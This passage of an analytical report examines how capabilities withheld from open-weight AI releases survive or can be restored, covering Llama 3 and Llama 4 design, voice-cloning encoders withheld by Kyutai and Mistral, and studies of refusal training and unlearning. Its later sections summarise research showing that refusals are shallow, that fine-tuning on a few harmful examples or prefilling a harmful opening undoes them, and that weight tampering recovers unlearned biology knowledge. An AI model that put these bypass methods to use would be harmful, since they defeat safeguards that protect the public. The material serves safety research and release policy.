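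| External diffusion decoder | Decoder and any connecting layers | Everything except image output | Nothing if frozen; possibly image planning if trained with the decoder |
| No encoder (Mel-LLM) | A projection layer | Text input and output | Nearly all speech processing |

The entries in the last column are based mainly on which weights each developer trained. Chameleon is the only model with a direct test of how much of the ability remains, and that test had no control. A frozen backbone is the clearest case, because training that doesn't change its weights can't add any ability to them.

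### What early fusion offers, and what it rules out

Meta moved away from modular designs with Llama 4, even though they are much easier to cut. Its product page, *Llama 4 models*, calls early fusion "a step change in intelligence from separate, frozen multimodal weights". In the announcement, Meta gives a more specific reason, that early fusion lets the backbone learn from large amounts of unlabelled text, images and video together. A model trained this way may plausibly reason better about a diagram and its caption, because the same layers have processed both from the beginning.

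It is hard to tell from Llama 4 how much better, because Meta trained it on more than 30 trillion tokens, over twice as many as Llama 3, and also gave it a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only a fraction of the weights. If Llama 4 understands pictures better, any of these changes could be responsible.

The Llama 3 results make the advantage look smaller than Meta's product page suggests. On PerceptionTest, a set of questions about short videos, the 70-billion-parameter model with its adapter answered 60.8% correctly, compared with 54.7% for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. On another video benchmark, ActivityNet-QA, it scored 56.3%, behind GPT-4o's 61.9%. Meta's researchers concluded that their adapters could compete with models that may have processed several media from the start of pretraining. The models differ in size and training data, so these comparisons show that adapters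 can work well but don't establish that the two approaches are equal.

Meta said the modular approach let separate teams work on vision and language at the same time, kept the different media from competing for the same weights, and ensured that text performance could not get worse. It said running the model also took less computation, because the backbone's largest layers did not have to process every part of an image. For Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, Meta said the biggest challenge in post-training was balancing several kinds of input, reasoning and conversation.

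Meta's reasons for building Llama 3 with separate image and speech parts had nothing to do with withholding them, but the design left that option open until the day of publication. A developer that chooses early fusion largely gives up this option before training starts, because no version of the backbone without image training will exist. If the developer later decides that image generation is too risky, it can damage or delete the output rows, keep the whole model private, or pay for a second pretraining run on text alone, which could cost about as much as the first run.

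Keeping a whole model private does not necessarily keep its abilities private. Meta announced a third Llama 4 model, Behemoth, but did not publish it, saying it was still in training. Meta had already trained Maverick partly to imitate Behemoth's outputs. Some of what Behemoth had learned therefore reached Maverick's published weights, even though they include none of Behemoth's parameters.

### Replacing a part that the developer left out

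According to Meta's model card, training the image parts of the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 took about 246,000 processor-hours on H100s. Restoring Chameleon's image output took four processor-hours on an older type of processor. If Meta had withheld Llama 3.2's image parts, the recovery cost R for an outsider repeating its work exactly would have been close to 1.

But few outsiders need an exact copy. Anyone who wants Llama 3 to respond to speech can transcribe a recording with Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech recogniser, and give the model the text. This requires no training. In Meta's own tests on a standard set of English recordings, the speech version of Llama 3 8B got 3.4% of words wrong and Whisper got 4.9% wrong. The difference was larger across 34 languages, where Llama 3 got 9.6% wrong and Whisper got 14.4% wrong. Transcription also loses the speaker's tone of voice. Still,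 from the day Meta released the text model, outsiders could for many purposes get most of what the company had withheld.

Other groups soon added speech directly to Llama 3 models. InfoQ's *University of Chinese Academy of Sciences Open-Sources Multimodal LLM LLaMA-Omni* (October 2024) describes a system that adds a speech encoder to the input of Llama 3.1 8B and a speech decoder to its output. The summary page *LLaMa-Omni* identifies the encoder as Whisper's and puts the training set at 200,000 spoken exchanges. The system can begin to respond after 226 milliseconds. Its developers needed far less than the 15 million hours of recordings that Meta used, because OpenAI had already trained the encoder.

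Outsiders can add abilities to the text model by training the model itself, not only by attaching adapters. Menlo's *Can llama learn to listen?* describes converting sounds into tokens and training Llama 3 to process them. The team gave a demonstration on 19 July 2024, before Meta had published the Llama 3 paper. Menlo's *Llama learns to talk* reports that by October the model could also answer aloud. The team calls its method early fusion, although the model had learned text long before it encountered any sound. Hume AI later built speech generators on the two smallest Llama 3.2 models, which Meta had released for text alone. Hume keeps its own audio encoder in a separate file, so it can choose which parts to publish, as Meta could.

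These projects show that a separate part can be entirely missing from a release and still be easy to replace. The definition of R assumes that an outsider has to build the missing component. When someone else has published a similar one, the outsider only has to connect it, so restoring the ability can become easier after the release without any change to the developer's files. Withholding Llama 3's speech parts may still have had an effect, because nobody has compared these projects with Meta's system on the same tests, and Meta's supported 34 languages.

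Adding speech was relatively easy here because Llama 3 is a text model. An outsider can give it transcribed words, or train an adapter to produce vectors like the word vectors in the public files. A component that translates between sound and an unpublished code would be harder to replace. An ability is also easier to replace when it is widely available, as speech recognition was in 2024. Meta could not have prevented these projects by guarding its own encoder more closely, because none of them used it.

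## Kyutai and Mistral: speech models released without the voice encoder

Kyutai, a non-profit research laboratory in Paris, and the French company Mistral AI have each published a text-to-speech model that can imitate a person from a few seconds of recorded speech. Both left out the encoder that analyses the recording, so the downloaded models speak only in the voices that come with them. A voice encoder is harder to replace than Llama 3's speech parts because its output is in a format that only the matching generator uses. However, the published files include the generator, which the developers trained to produce whatever voice the encoder's output specifies.

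### How a speech model copies a voice

A text-to-speech model needs both the words and the voice as input. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (2018) distinguishes the text, which controls the content of the speech, from the speaker's identity, which covers characteristics such as pitch, speed and accent. Some early systems learned a fixed group of speakers, each with an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusted along with the network's weights. Voice cloning extends this to someone outside the training data, using a few minutes or even a few seconds of speech. In the 2018 paper, altering a voice's embedding could also change its gender or accent, so those traits must have been among the things it represented.

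In the systems discussed here, an encoder E computes the voice information v from a recording r, and a generator G produces speech from the text and v:

v = E(r), speech = G(text, v).

Engineers say that v "conditions" the generator. The encoder has to run only once for each voice, because software can save v in a file and reuse it with any text. *Pocket TTS*, Kyutai's documentation for a small model it published later, recommends this to users who want speed, because processing a recording is relatively slow and loading a saved voice is very fast.

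A developer can use the same property to withhold voice cloning. It runs E on recordings of its choice and publishes G with the resulting v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, but keeps E. Users choose one of these preset voices and type their text. The speech sounds as good as it would with the full system, because G receives the same numbers E would have given it. Without E, users can't get v for any other recording.

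### Kyutai TTS 1.6B

Kyutai released Kyutai TTS 1.6B on 3 July 2025. It generates speech in English and French and, despite its name, has 1.8 billion parameters, according to the model card. *Streaming Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Delayed Streams Modeling* (Zeghidour, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. A codec, which compresses sound into tokens and expands them again, represents each second of speech as 12.5 frames of 32 tokens each. The model produces these frames 1.28 seconds behind the text, so it always has a little of the upcoming text when it generates speech.

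The voice comes from a ten-second sample. During training, the team took each sample from outside the passage the model was learning to produce, so the sample could not reveal the passage's words and helped mainly by showing how the speaker sounds. An encoder turned the sample into a fixed-size embedding, which cross-attention layers passed to the backbone, much as Llama 3's adapter passes on image information. The model accepts up to five speakers at once and can produce a dialogue between two of them. Because the team trained the encoder and the backbone together, they developed their own way of representing voices.

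Kyutai trained the model on 750,000 batches of 64 speech extracts. Each extract was 150 seconds long according to the paper and 120 according to the model card, so the total is between 1.6 and 2 million hours, counting repeats. The team left out the voice embedding a fifth of the time. The rest of the time, the model learned to match a voice as well as read a text.

Kyutai published the weights under a licence that permits commercial use, but withheld the speaker encoder. Its launch page says it did this "to ensure people's voices are only cloned consensually", and its announcement says the purpose was to prevent abuse. According to the model card, Kyutai preferred this restriction to an audio watermark, which users of an open model can switch off.

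Zeghidour and colleagues describe a second measure. Speech models often use classifier-free guidance, which makes the output follow its instructions more closely. The software computes the scores for the next audio token twice, once with the text and the voice (l₁) and once with neither (l₀), and then exaggerates the difference:

l = l₀ + α(l₁ − l₀),

where α is usually 2. This requires a model that can also produce speech without being told whose voice to use. Kyutai wanted the public model to work "only with proper speaker embeddings from our speaker encoder". The team therefore fine-tuned it to produce the guided result in a single pass, with no need for l₀. This also made the model faster. The paper puts the fine-tuning at 2,400 training steps and the model card at 24,000.

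The restriction on Kyutai TTS combines both approaches. Kyutai withholds the encoder, and the fine-tuning changes the weights that everyone can download to suppress something the model could previously do. Zeghidour and colleagues don't report any attempt to use the fine-tuned model without a proper embedding, so it is hard to know how much the fine-tuning adds.

### How closely the model copies a voice

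Speaker similarity compares a generated recording with the sample that it is supposed to match. Usually, a separate speaker-recognition network turns the two recordings into vectors a and b, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them,

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

often multiplied by 100. Kyutai published these scores at launch, from tests on 15 news articles in each language:

| Model | English | French |
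|---|---|---|
| CSM (open) | 82.5 | not tested |
| Kyutai TTS 1.6B, with its encoder | 77.1 | 78.7 |
| Chatterbox (open) | 70.3 | not tested |
| Dia (open) | 69.7 | 61.1 |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 (commercial) | 57.4 | 63.8 |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 (commercial) | 48.3 | 53.1 |
| Orpheus (open) | 34.6 | not tested |

Anyone could download CSM, and in English it already copied voices more closely than the system whose encoder Kyutai was withholding. The comparison was slightly unfair to Kyutai, because its model read each article in one go while CSM read it sentence by sentence. In the later paper, Kyutai's model also worked in short turns and scored higher than CSM, by 84.1 to 83.1 for a single English speaker and by 77.7 to 65.8 in dialogues. Listeners also chose which of two clips sounded more like the reference. The ratings that Zeghidour and colleagues calculated from these choices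 imply that a listener would prefer Kyutai's model to CSM about 63% of the time.

Judging by these results, withholding the encoder probably protected French speakers more than English speakers, at least for a few months. Someone who wanted to impersonate a single English speaker could get about the same likeness from CSM. In French, Kyutai's model averaged 80.5 in short turns, compared with 55.0 for Dia, the only open rival in the test that supported French. A multilingual version of Chatterbox came out too late for Zeghidour and colleagues to test.

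### Consent and the voice library

Kyutai supplied hundreds of ready-made voices with the model. The library includes voices from speech datasets such as VCTK, Expresso and EARS, along with French recordings and several characters performed by a voice actor. Kyutai also invited volunteers to donate their voices. From June 2025 to February 2026, it received 374 submissions, of which 228 passed verification.

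People who donated their voices gave up the protection that the missing encoder offered everyone else. Kyutai published their recordings under CC0, which places no restrictions on reuse. In its *Privacy Policy* for the project, Kyutai admits that it has limited means of enforcing its rules once a voice is public, and tells people who fear harmful uses of their voice not to consent. It also promises to delete a voice on request by updating its public datasets, but in its *Terms of Use* it promises only to try to remove the recording from pending releases and internal databases. Neither promise covers copies that other people have already downloaded.

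For the other voices, it is less clear what "consensually" means. A licence to redistribute a recording does not clearly mean that the speaker agreed to have new speech generated in their voice. Kyutai's library includes Charles de Gaulle, who died in 1970, from a recording that the page attributes to his Appeal of 18 June 1940. The note beside it discusses whether the recording is in the public domain. This case is fairly harmless, but it shows that Kyutai sometimes relied on a copyright check alone.

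A fixed voice library is stricter than many hosted services, which let customers upload a recording and have it cloned. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish speech system whose developers keep the weights private and require users to state that they have the speaker's consent. For professional clones, the speaker must also read a text live so that the software can compare the voices. Instant clones have no such check, and the developers concede that only the user's statement prevents misuse. Kyutai TTS 1.6B doesn't let users submit recordings, so it doesn't rely on such a statement. However, honest users can't clone their own voices either, unless they donate them to the public.

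### A smaller model that clones voices

By September 2025, Kyutai had also published tts-0.75b-en-public, an English model with 750 million parameters. Kyutai trained it on 88,000 hours of speech from public datasets so that researchers could compare it fairly with other systems. The model has no speaker encoder and copies a voice by prefixing, which means it treats a voice sample as the beginning of the audio and continues in the same voice.

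Prefixing turns the sample into tokens using only the codec's own encoder, which Kyutai had already published, so there was no separate voice component to leave out. In the model card, Kyutai reports a similarity score of 74.9%, compared with 80.9% for the main model. It describes the lower score as in line with existing models such as CSM and concludes that "it thus seems safe to open source it".

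This is an argument about marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what is already available. It's reasonable for one more mediocre cloning model, but it would also nearly justify publishing the encoder that Kyutai withheld. CSM averaged 74.4 in English because it did badly in dialogues, and for a single speaker it was within about a point of Kyutai's main model. Someone who phones a bank or a grandparent in another person's voice needs only that one voice. The argument also sets no fixed limit, because each release raises the standard that the next one may match.

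It is unclear how much of the difference between Kyutai's two models comes from the speaker encoder, because the smaller model also had far less training data. *JoyVoice* (2025) reports that adding a speaker embedding to its own speech model substantially improved voice similarity, although the model got more words wrong. A dedicated embedding therefore probably helps, though this evidence is indirect. Kyutai also had a version of its public model that produced twice as many tokens per frame and copied voices better, scoring 0.71 instead of 0.67 on a standard set of audiobook recordings. It released the weaker version without explaining why.

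*Text-To-Speech*, Kyutai's list of models on Hugging Face, at one point showed about 100,000 downloads for the model that clones voices and 56,000 for the 1.6B model. These counts include automated downloads and don't show how people used the model. They do suggest that it spread beyond a small circle of researchers, despite a label recommending it for scientific comparison.

### Pocket TTS and the move to access terms

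On 13 January 2026, Kyutai announced Pocket TTS, which it advertised as "a tiny TTS with any voice you like". The model has 100 million parameters and needs no graphics processor. On a MacBook Air, it generates speech about six times faster than real time. According to *Text-to-speech*, Kyutai's overview of its models, users can clone the voice from any audio sample when they run the model on their own machine. In April, Kyutai added five more languages.

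Kyutai now relied on terms of use to require consent for voice cloning. The download page, a copy of which survives as Kyutai's *Pocket TTS*, requires users to log in and review conditions that forbid cloning "without explicit and lawful consent". Talemate's *Pocket TTS*, a user guide for a program that can run the model, confirms that cloning requires accepting these terms. Kyutai's list on Hugging Face also includes a second version, pocket-tts-without-voice-cloning, so the laboratory could still separate cloning from ordinary speech and chose to offer both versions.

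The new arrangement is a much weaker safeguard than the old one. Anyone with an account can accept the terms and then clone a neighbour's voice on their own computer, where Kyutai cannot see it. The terms may discourage companies and give Kyutai grounds for a complaint, as Meta's licence did for Chameleon. Kyutai's documentation for Pocket TTS lists projects that use the model, including one that lets players of the video game *Hogwarts Legacy* talk to characters "with their original voice". Actors recorded those voices, and the entry doesn't mention whether they agreed to this use.

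Kyutai doesn't explain the change in the documentation or the overview. It may have applied the same marginal-risk argument as before. Other cloning tools were easy to find by then. *RVCBench* (2026), a February study of defences against voice cloning, calls unauthorised cloning "inexpensive and scalable". In April, the *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) made the weights of another cloning model public and urged those who deploy it to consider safeguards such as consent checks. Kyutai may also have thought that such a small model copied voices less faithfully, but its documentation for Pocket TTS gives no similarity scores. In the overview, Kyutai still directs people who want more voices for the 1.6B model to the donation scheme, so it does not seem to have given up the original restriction.

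### Voxtral TTS

Mistral released Voxtral TTS on 23 March 2026. According to Mistral's announcement, *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026), the system consists of a backbone with 3.4 billion parameters, an acoustic transformer with 390 million and a codec with 300 million. It speaks nine languages and can copy a voice from as little as three seconds of audio.

Voxtral processes the voice sample with the encoder half of its codec, rather than with a separate speaker encoder like Kyutai's. As Liu, Tacnet, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Voxtral TTS*, the encoder converts each second of the sample into 12.5 frames. Each frame consists of one "semantic" token, which mainly represents what the person is saying, and 36 "acoustic" tokens, which represent how it sounds. The system adds up the embeddings of a frame's tokens, so each frame fills one position in the sequence, and the text comes after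 the frames. The backbone then generates one semantic token for each frame of new speech, the acoustic transformer generates the 36 acoustic tokens, and the decoder half of the codec turns the frames into sound.

Each example in Mistral's training data contained a voice sample, a text, and a recording of that text. The generator received the first two and learned to produce the third. As with Kyutai's model, training therefore rewarded it for carrying the voice over from the sample to new words.

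The public files lack the codec's encoder. vLLM's *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a guide to running the model, warns that supplying a voice sample fails with an error about "encoder weights which are not available in the open-source checkpoint". The built-in voices work normally, so they must come with the download already encoded. Mistral calls the codec symmetric, so the encoder should have about 150 million parameters, or less than 4% of the whole system. Mistral had to include the decoder because the model cannot produce sound without it.

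Readers of Mistral's publications could easily miss that it withheld the encoder. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues describe a model that can imitate a voice from a three-second sample and state that Mistral is releasing the weights, but they do not mention the encoder. Mistral's model card, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, lists "easy adaptation to new voices" among the key features, alongside the 20 preset voices. Further down, Mistral refers users who want to customise a voice to AI Studio, its hosted service.

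### Safety or commerce

Mistral does not explain in its announcement, model card or paper why it withheld the encoder weights. It does say that the licence forbids commercial use because the preset voices come from datasets with the same restriction.

Mistral sells the voice cloning it left out of the open release. Users of its studio can record their own voices, and the company charges $0.016 per thousand characters of speech through its API. Cloning also seems to be what Voxtral does best. In Mistral's own tests, listeners preferred Voxtral to ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in 58.3% of comparisons using each company's standard voices, and in 68.4% when both systems copied a voice from a sample. Mistral would therefore have an obvious motive for keeping cloning in the paid product.

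But the licence weakens the commercial explanation, because it already bars businesses from using the downloaded model for profit, so most paying customers would have needed the hosted service anyway. Leaving out the encoder would mainly have affected hobbyists, researchers and people who ignore licences, including fraudsters. Mistral may well have considered fraud, since Kyutai had withheld an encoder for that reason eight months earlier. A hosted service also lets a company block abusive customers or ask for proof of consent, but Mistral's announcement mentions no such checks. The model card makes users responsible for obeying the law and avoiding misuse, and forbids violating other people's rights, but it doesn't mention a speaker's consent.

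Mistral's publications therefore support the commercial explanation better than the safety one, though they rule out neither, and the company may have had both in mind. The motive does not affect the risk of the downloaded files, because the encoder is missing either way. It matters more for predicting what Mistral will do next. If the company withheld cloning to protect sales, it might publish the encoder once the product is obsolete, but if it did so for safety, it would need some other reason to publish. Kyutai's example suggests that a company may not apply even a stated safety reason to its next model.

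### What remains in the published generators

A user who downloads Kyutai TTS 1.6B or Voxtral has G and a limited set of vectors or token sequences, but cannot compute E(r) for a new recording. G can still follow a voice it is given. The same layers produce one library voice from v₁ and another from v₂, and they would produce a stranger's voice if given the right v. When Kyutai's staff add a donated voice to the library, they compute a new embedding and leave the published model unchanged.

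Kyutai and Mistral trained their generators on the output of the voice encoders, and the weights they published perform most of the voice imitation. This is the main difference from Llama 3, whose frozen backbone had learned nothing from sound, and it makes voice cloning closer to Chameleon's image generation. But the voice encoders are entirely missing, whereas Chameleon's damaged rows were still in the file and the tokens they had to score were public.

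Outsiders may try to rebuild a missing encoder. Neither developer has published an estimate of what this would cost, so there is no value of R to compare with Chameleon's. The encoder may be a small fraction of the system, but its size is a poor guide to the cost of replacing it, because a replacement would have to match a private format closely enough for listeners to recognise a particular person. An approximate match might produce a pleasant voice that does not sound like that person.

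A developer that wanted to publish a generator without this latent capability could train it on only a few voices, so that it never learned to follow an unfamiliar one. That would probably make the speech worse, because a model also learns pronunciation, rhythm and emotion from the variety of speakers in a large dataset. Or the developer could fine-tune the finished generator to respond only to the presets, which would again be suppression. Withholding the encoder takes less work than either option and does not affect the quality of the preset voices, which helps explain why two developers chose it.

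The practical value of withholding the encoder also depends on which other models people can download. Few impersonators working in English would bother to rebuild it when Pocket TTS runs on a laptop and can copy the voice in any sample. That may not hold for Voxtral's less common languages. Listeners preferred Voxtral's cloned voices to ElevenLabs Flash in 79.8% of comparisons in Hindi and 72.9% in Arabic, compared with 60.8% in English. These tests used only two speakers per language and compared Voxtral with a commercial rival, so they don't show how well open models can clone Hindi or Arabic speakers. If the open alternatives in those languages are poor, withholding the encoder protects their speakers more than English speakers, until someone publishes a better open model.

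## What fine-tuning changes: experiments on suppressed capabilities

Kyutai and Mistral could withhold voice cloning because it depends on a separate encoder. A language model has no separate component that holds its knowledge of pathogens or explosives, so a developer who wants to restrict that knowledge has to filter the pretraining data or fine-tune the finished model. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more common. Since 2023, researchers have measured what it changes inside a model and how much retraining restores the suppressed ability.

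### Why a suppressed ability usually survives

Refusal training gives a model harmful requests x paired with refusals r, and adjusts the weights θ to reduce

loss(θ) = −log P(r | x; θ),

averaged over the examples. P(r | x; θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ answers x with r, so the loss depends only on the model's output. A model that has forgotten its chemistry and a model that knows the chemistry but declines to discuss it can have exactly the same loss. Nothing in the objective rewards erasing the ability.

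Refusal training starts with weights that already contain the ability, changes them in small steps and stops once the model refuses reliably. Teaching a model to open with an apology takes a much smaller change than removing knowledge of chemistry from layers that all subjects share. Developers also usually mix in ordinary requests to keep the model useful, and training on these penalises damage to the shared layers.

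This reasoning makes it likely that the ability survives, but only an inspection of fine-tuned models could show whether it does.

### The wrapper account

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) carried out such an inspection in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They concluded that if pretraining has taught a model to compute f(x), fine-tuning typically produces a model that computes g(f(x)), where g is a small transformation they call a wrapper. The model still computes f(x), but its output no longer shows the result.

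To test this, the team needed models whose abilities it knew exactly. It built some with Tracr, software that translates a hand-written program into a transformer's weights. It trained others on strings of letters from a formal grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs. In the main experiment, the team pretrained a model to count the a's in a string, then fine-tuned it to count the b's. In some versions, every string in the fine-tuning data had exactly one more b than a, so the model could answer correctly by still counting the a's and learning only a wrapper that added one.

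Many of the fine-tuned models did badly at counting a's, but they still had the old ability. Deleting just 5 to 15 neurons improved their counting of a's and worsened their counting of b's, so those neurons seem to have contained the wrapper. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, could usually recover the number of a's. In the Tracr models, the attention maps, which show what other tokens the model draws on, still focused on the a's. Each of these methods can mislead on its own, so the main evidence is that they agree.

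The team also retrained the models on the original task and measured how quickly they recovered. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on b's, models pretrained to count both letters counted a's well again within 100 to 1,000 steps of retraining. Models whose pretraining had rarely included counting b's needed about 3,000. A control model trained to count b's but never a's took 4,500, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights). In the least favourable case, earlier training on a's therefore saved about a third of the steps, much less than the phrase "a few gradient steps" in the paper's abstract suggests.

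A more realistic test used TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories. The models learned to write stories with features such as a plot twist, and the team then tried three fine-tuning methods to stop them from writing twists. Two of the methods worked poorly, leaving twists in 31 to 69% of stories. The third reduced the share to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never seen a twist. After 30 steps of retraining, models treated with the third method wrote twists in 44 to 56% of their stories, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, the shares were 69 to 81% for the treated models and 44% for the control, and by 3,000 steps the control wrote twists about as often as they did. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories, and the exact figures are weak evidence. The direction of the results does agree with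 the counting experiments.

The account applies to ordinary fine-tuning, with learning rates ten to a thousand times lower than in pretraining. When the team used a higher rate and removed the numerical link between a's and b's, the attention maps of the Tracr models changed, so heavier training can alter an ability. A small model with one isolated skill may also behave differently from a language model with thousands of overlapping ones. Still, the account fits a result from a much larger model, Chameleon, whose image generation Anole's developers restored by retraining part of the output head.

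### Refusals that are a few tokens deep

In large chat models, much of the wrapper seems to consist of the first few words of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two such models 330 harmful requests in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

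These openings are enough to make even a model without safety training look safe. The base versions of Llama and Gemma gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests, but to only 2.1% and 1.0% when the researchers made every reply start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base models had already learned from ordinary text that help does not usually follow a refusal. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its visible effect by making such an opening more likely.

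To see whether this is what happens, the team compared the chat and base models at each position k of a harmful answer y, using

D(k) = KL( P_chat(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when both models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. It was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer has begun, a chat model continues it much as the base model would. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42% of cases when given the first five tokens of such an answer, and in 57% when given the first 40.

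The arithmetic of the objective allows this. A model's probability of giving a harmful answer h is the product

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁),

so training can bring the whole product close to zero by reducing the first factor alone. The training data do little to correct this. People who write example replies hardly ever start explaining how to build a bomb and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the program scores replies that the model itself produces, and a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful continuations that would lower its score.

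Fine-tuning quickly removes refusals of this kind. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens of its answers. Six steps can hardly have taught the model the content of those answers, so most of it must have come from pretraining.

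Developers can train a model to refuse even after its reply has begun harmfully. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 256 examples of replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. When a reply began with 40 harmful tokens, the new version continued harmfully in 4.5% of cases, compared with 57% for the original. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that raised the average suppression of unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 under standard training to 9.0, on the paper's scale. These gains help mainly against people who can influence a model's input or the start of its reply. Against adversarial fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues' new version did better than the original in several cases but remained vulnerable.

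### Unlearning

Refusal training is meant to change what a model will say. Unlearning has the more ambitious aim of removing the knowledge itself. Developers typically use one set of texts that the model should forget and another that it should retain. In circuit breaking, for example, training pushes the model's internal vectors for the forget set away from their original directions while keeping those for the retain set as they were. This objective acts on the model's internals, but it measures only their present state, not how much retraining would undo the change.

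Refusal training and unlearning also need different tests. Researchers test refusals by checking whether a model complies with harmful requests. They test unlearning by checking what the model knows, often with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions used as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

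Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. They then tried to recover the unlearned knowledge with cleverly written prompts and by tampering, which means altering the model's weights or internal vectors. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy and a conversation quality score for the best version from each method.

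| Method | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
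| Representation rerouting (circuit breaking) | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

A tester who only wrote prompts would have concluded that most of these methods worked. After representation rerouting, the model stayed fluent but scored near chance on the biology questions, and the best prompt raised its accuracy by only two percentage points. Tampering raised its accuracy to 66%. All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. One step on 64 examples can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of varied questions, so the knowledge must largely have been in the model already.

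WMDP-Bio is easy to game. The later *Deep Ignorance* paper reports that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so part of the recovery could be a return of test-taking habits. That can't explain all of it, because every method except TAR ended at 57% or higher.

Che and colleagues also found that the better of their two main kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best prompt on 64 of 65 unlearned models, and at least as well as a private set of prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them. A short tampering test is therefore a fairly cautious way to estimate what prompts might someday extract, and users of an open-weight model can do the same tampering themselves. According to the paper, Meta did not report such tests in its safety work on Llama 2 and Llama 3, whereas OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss adversarially before releasing it.

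All of these models derive from Llama 3 8B, and others might behave differently. However, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the November update of the *International AI Safety Report*, cite several unlearning studies for the figure of fewer than 100 examples mentioned earlier. They add that people with the skill to fine-tune a model can often also reverse methods that remove a concept such as violence from its internal representations. They conclude that technical safeguards for open-weight models "remain immature".

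### A control: models that never saw the text

Fast recovery suggests that an ability was present all along, but only if a model that had never learned the material would take longer to pick it up. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, from AISI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained the baseline model on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats.

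The filter began with a list of terms extracted from 24,453 papers on dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful applications. The strong version discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. In the final phase, a weaker version used a small classifier to select which of these documents to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as the baseline on general knowledge and common sense. For comparison, the team also suppressed the unfiltered baseline's biology knowledge with circuit breaking.

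Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking looked about equally effective. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, while filtering did slightly better when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The team then fine-tuned the models on the original dual-use papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times longer than the suppressed ones.

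Harmless fine-tuning gives even stronger evidence that suppressed knowledge remains in a model's weights. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the suppressed models rapidly regained their knowledge of dual-use biology, and the filtered models didn't improve at all. General articles could not have taught the suppressed models this material. These results agree with Marosi and Antal's comparison of chess models that had never learned a skill with models that had lost it.

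The experiment also gives a rough lower limit for the recovery cost R. The attack used 305 million tokens, and the original training used 550 billion:

305 × 10⁶ / (550 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.0006.

Since the filtered models were still resistant at that point, R must be higher than this. However, most of the 550 billion tokens had nothing to do with biology. If the removed documents were of average length, they contained about 46 billion tokens, and using that figure instead raises the lower limit on R to only 0.7%. The experiment shows that absent knowledge takes much more training to restore than suppressed knowledge, but it doesn't show that restoring it takes nearly as much training as learning it in the first place.

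O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attack was small in absolute terms. Each run took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, and anyone who can do that could continue for longer at little extra expense. They expect data to be the harder obstacle. The WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. An attacker who already has such material may also need the model less.

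The evidence has other limits. The models were weak for their size because the team stopped training once the baseline answered about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. They were also not trained to follow instructions. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from giving practical help in a laboratory, and a better attack might have succeeded sooner.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information in a text it is given, but circuit breaking can make up for this weakness. Models with circuit breaking often failed to answer a question even when a passage they were given contained the answer. Applying both methods to one model protected it against a wider range of attacks than either did alone, but no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages.

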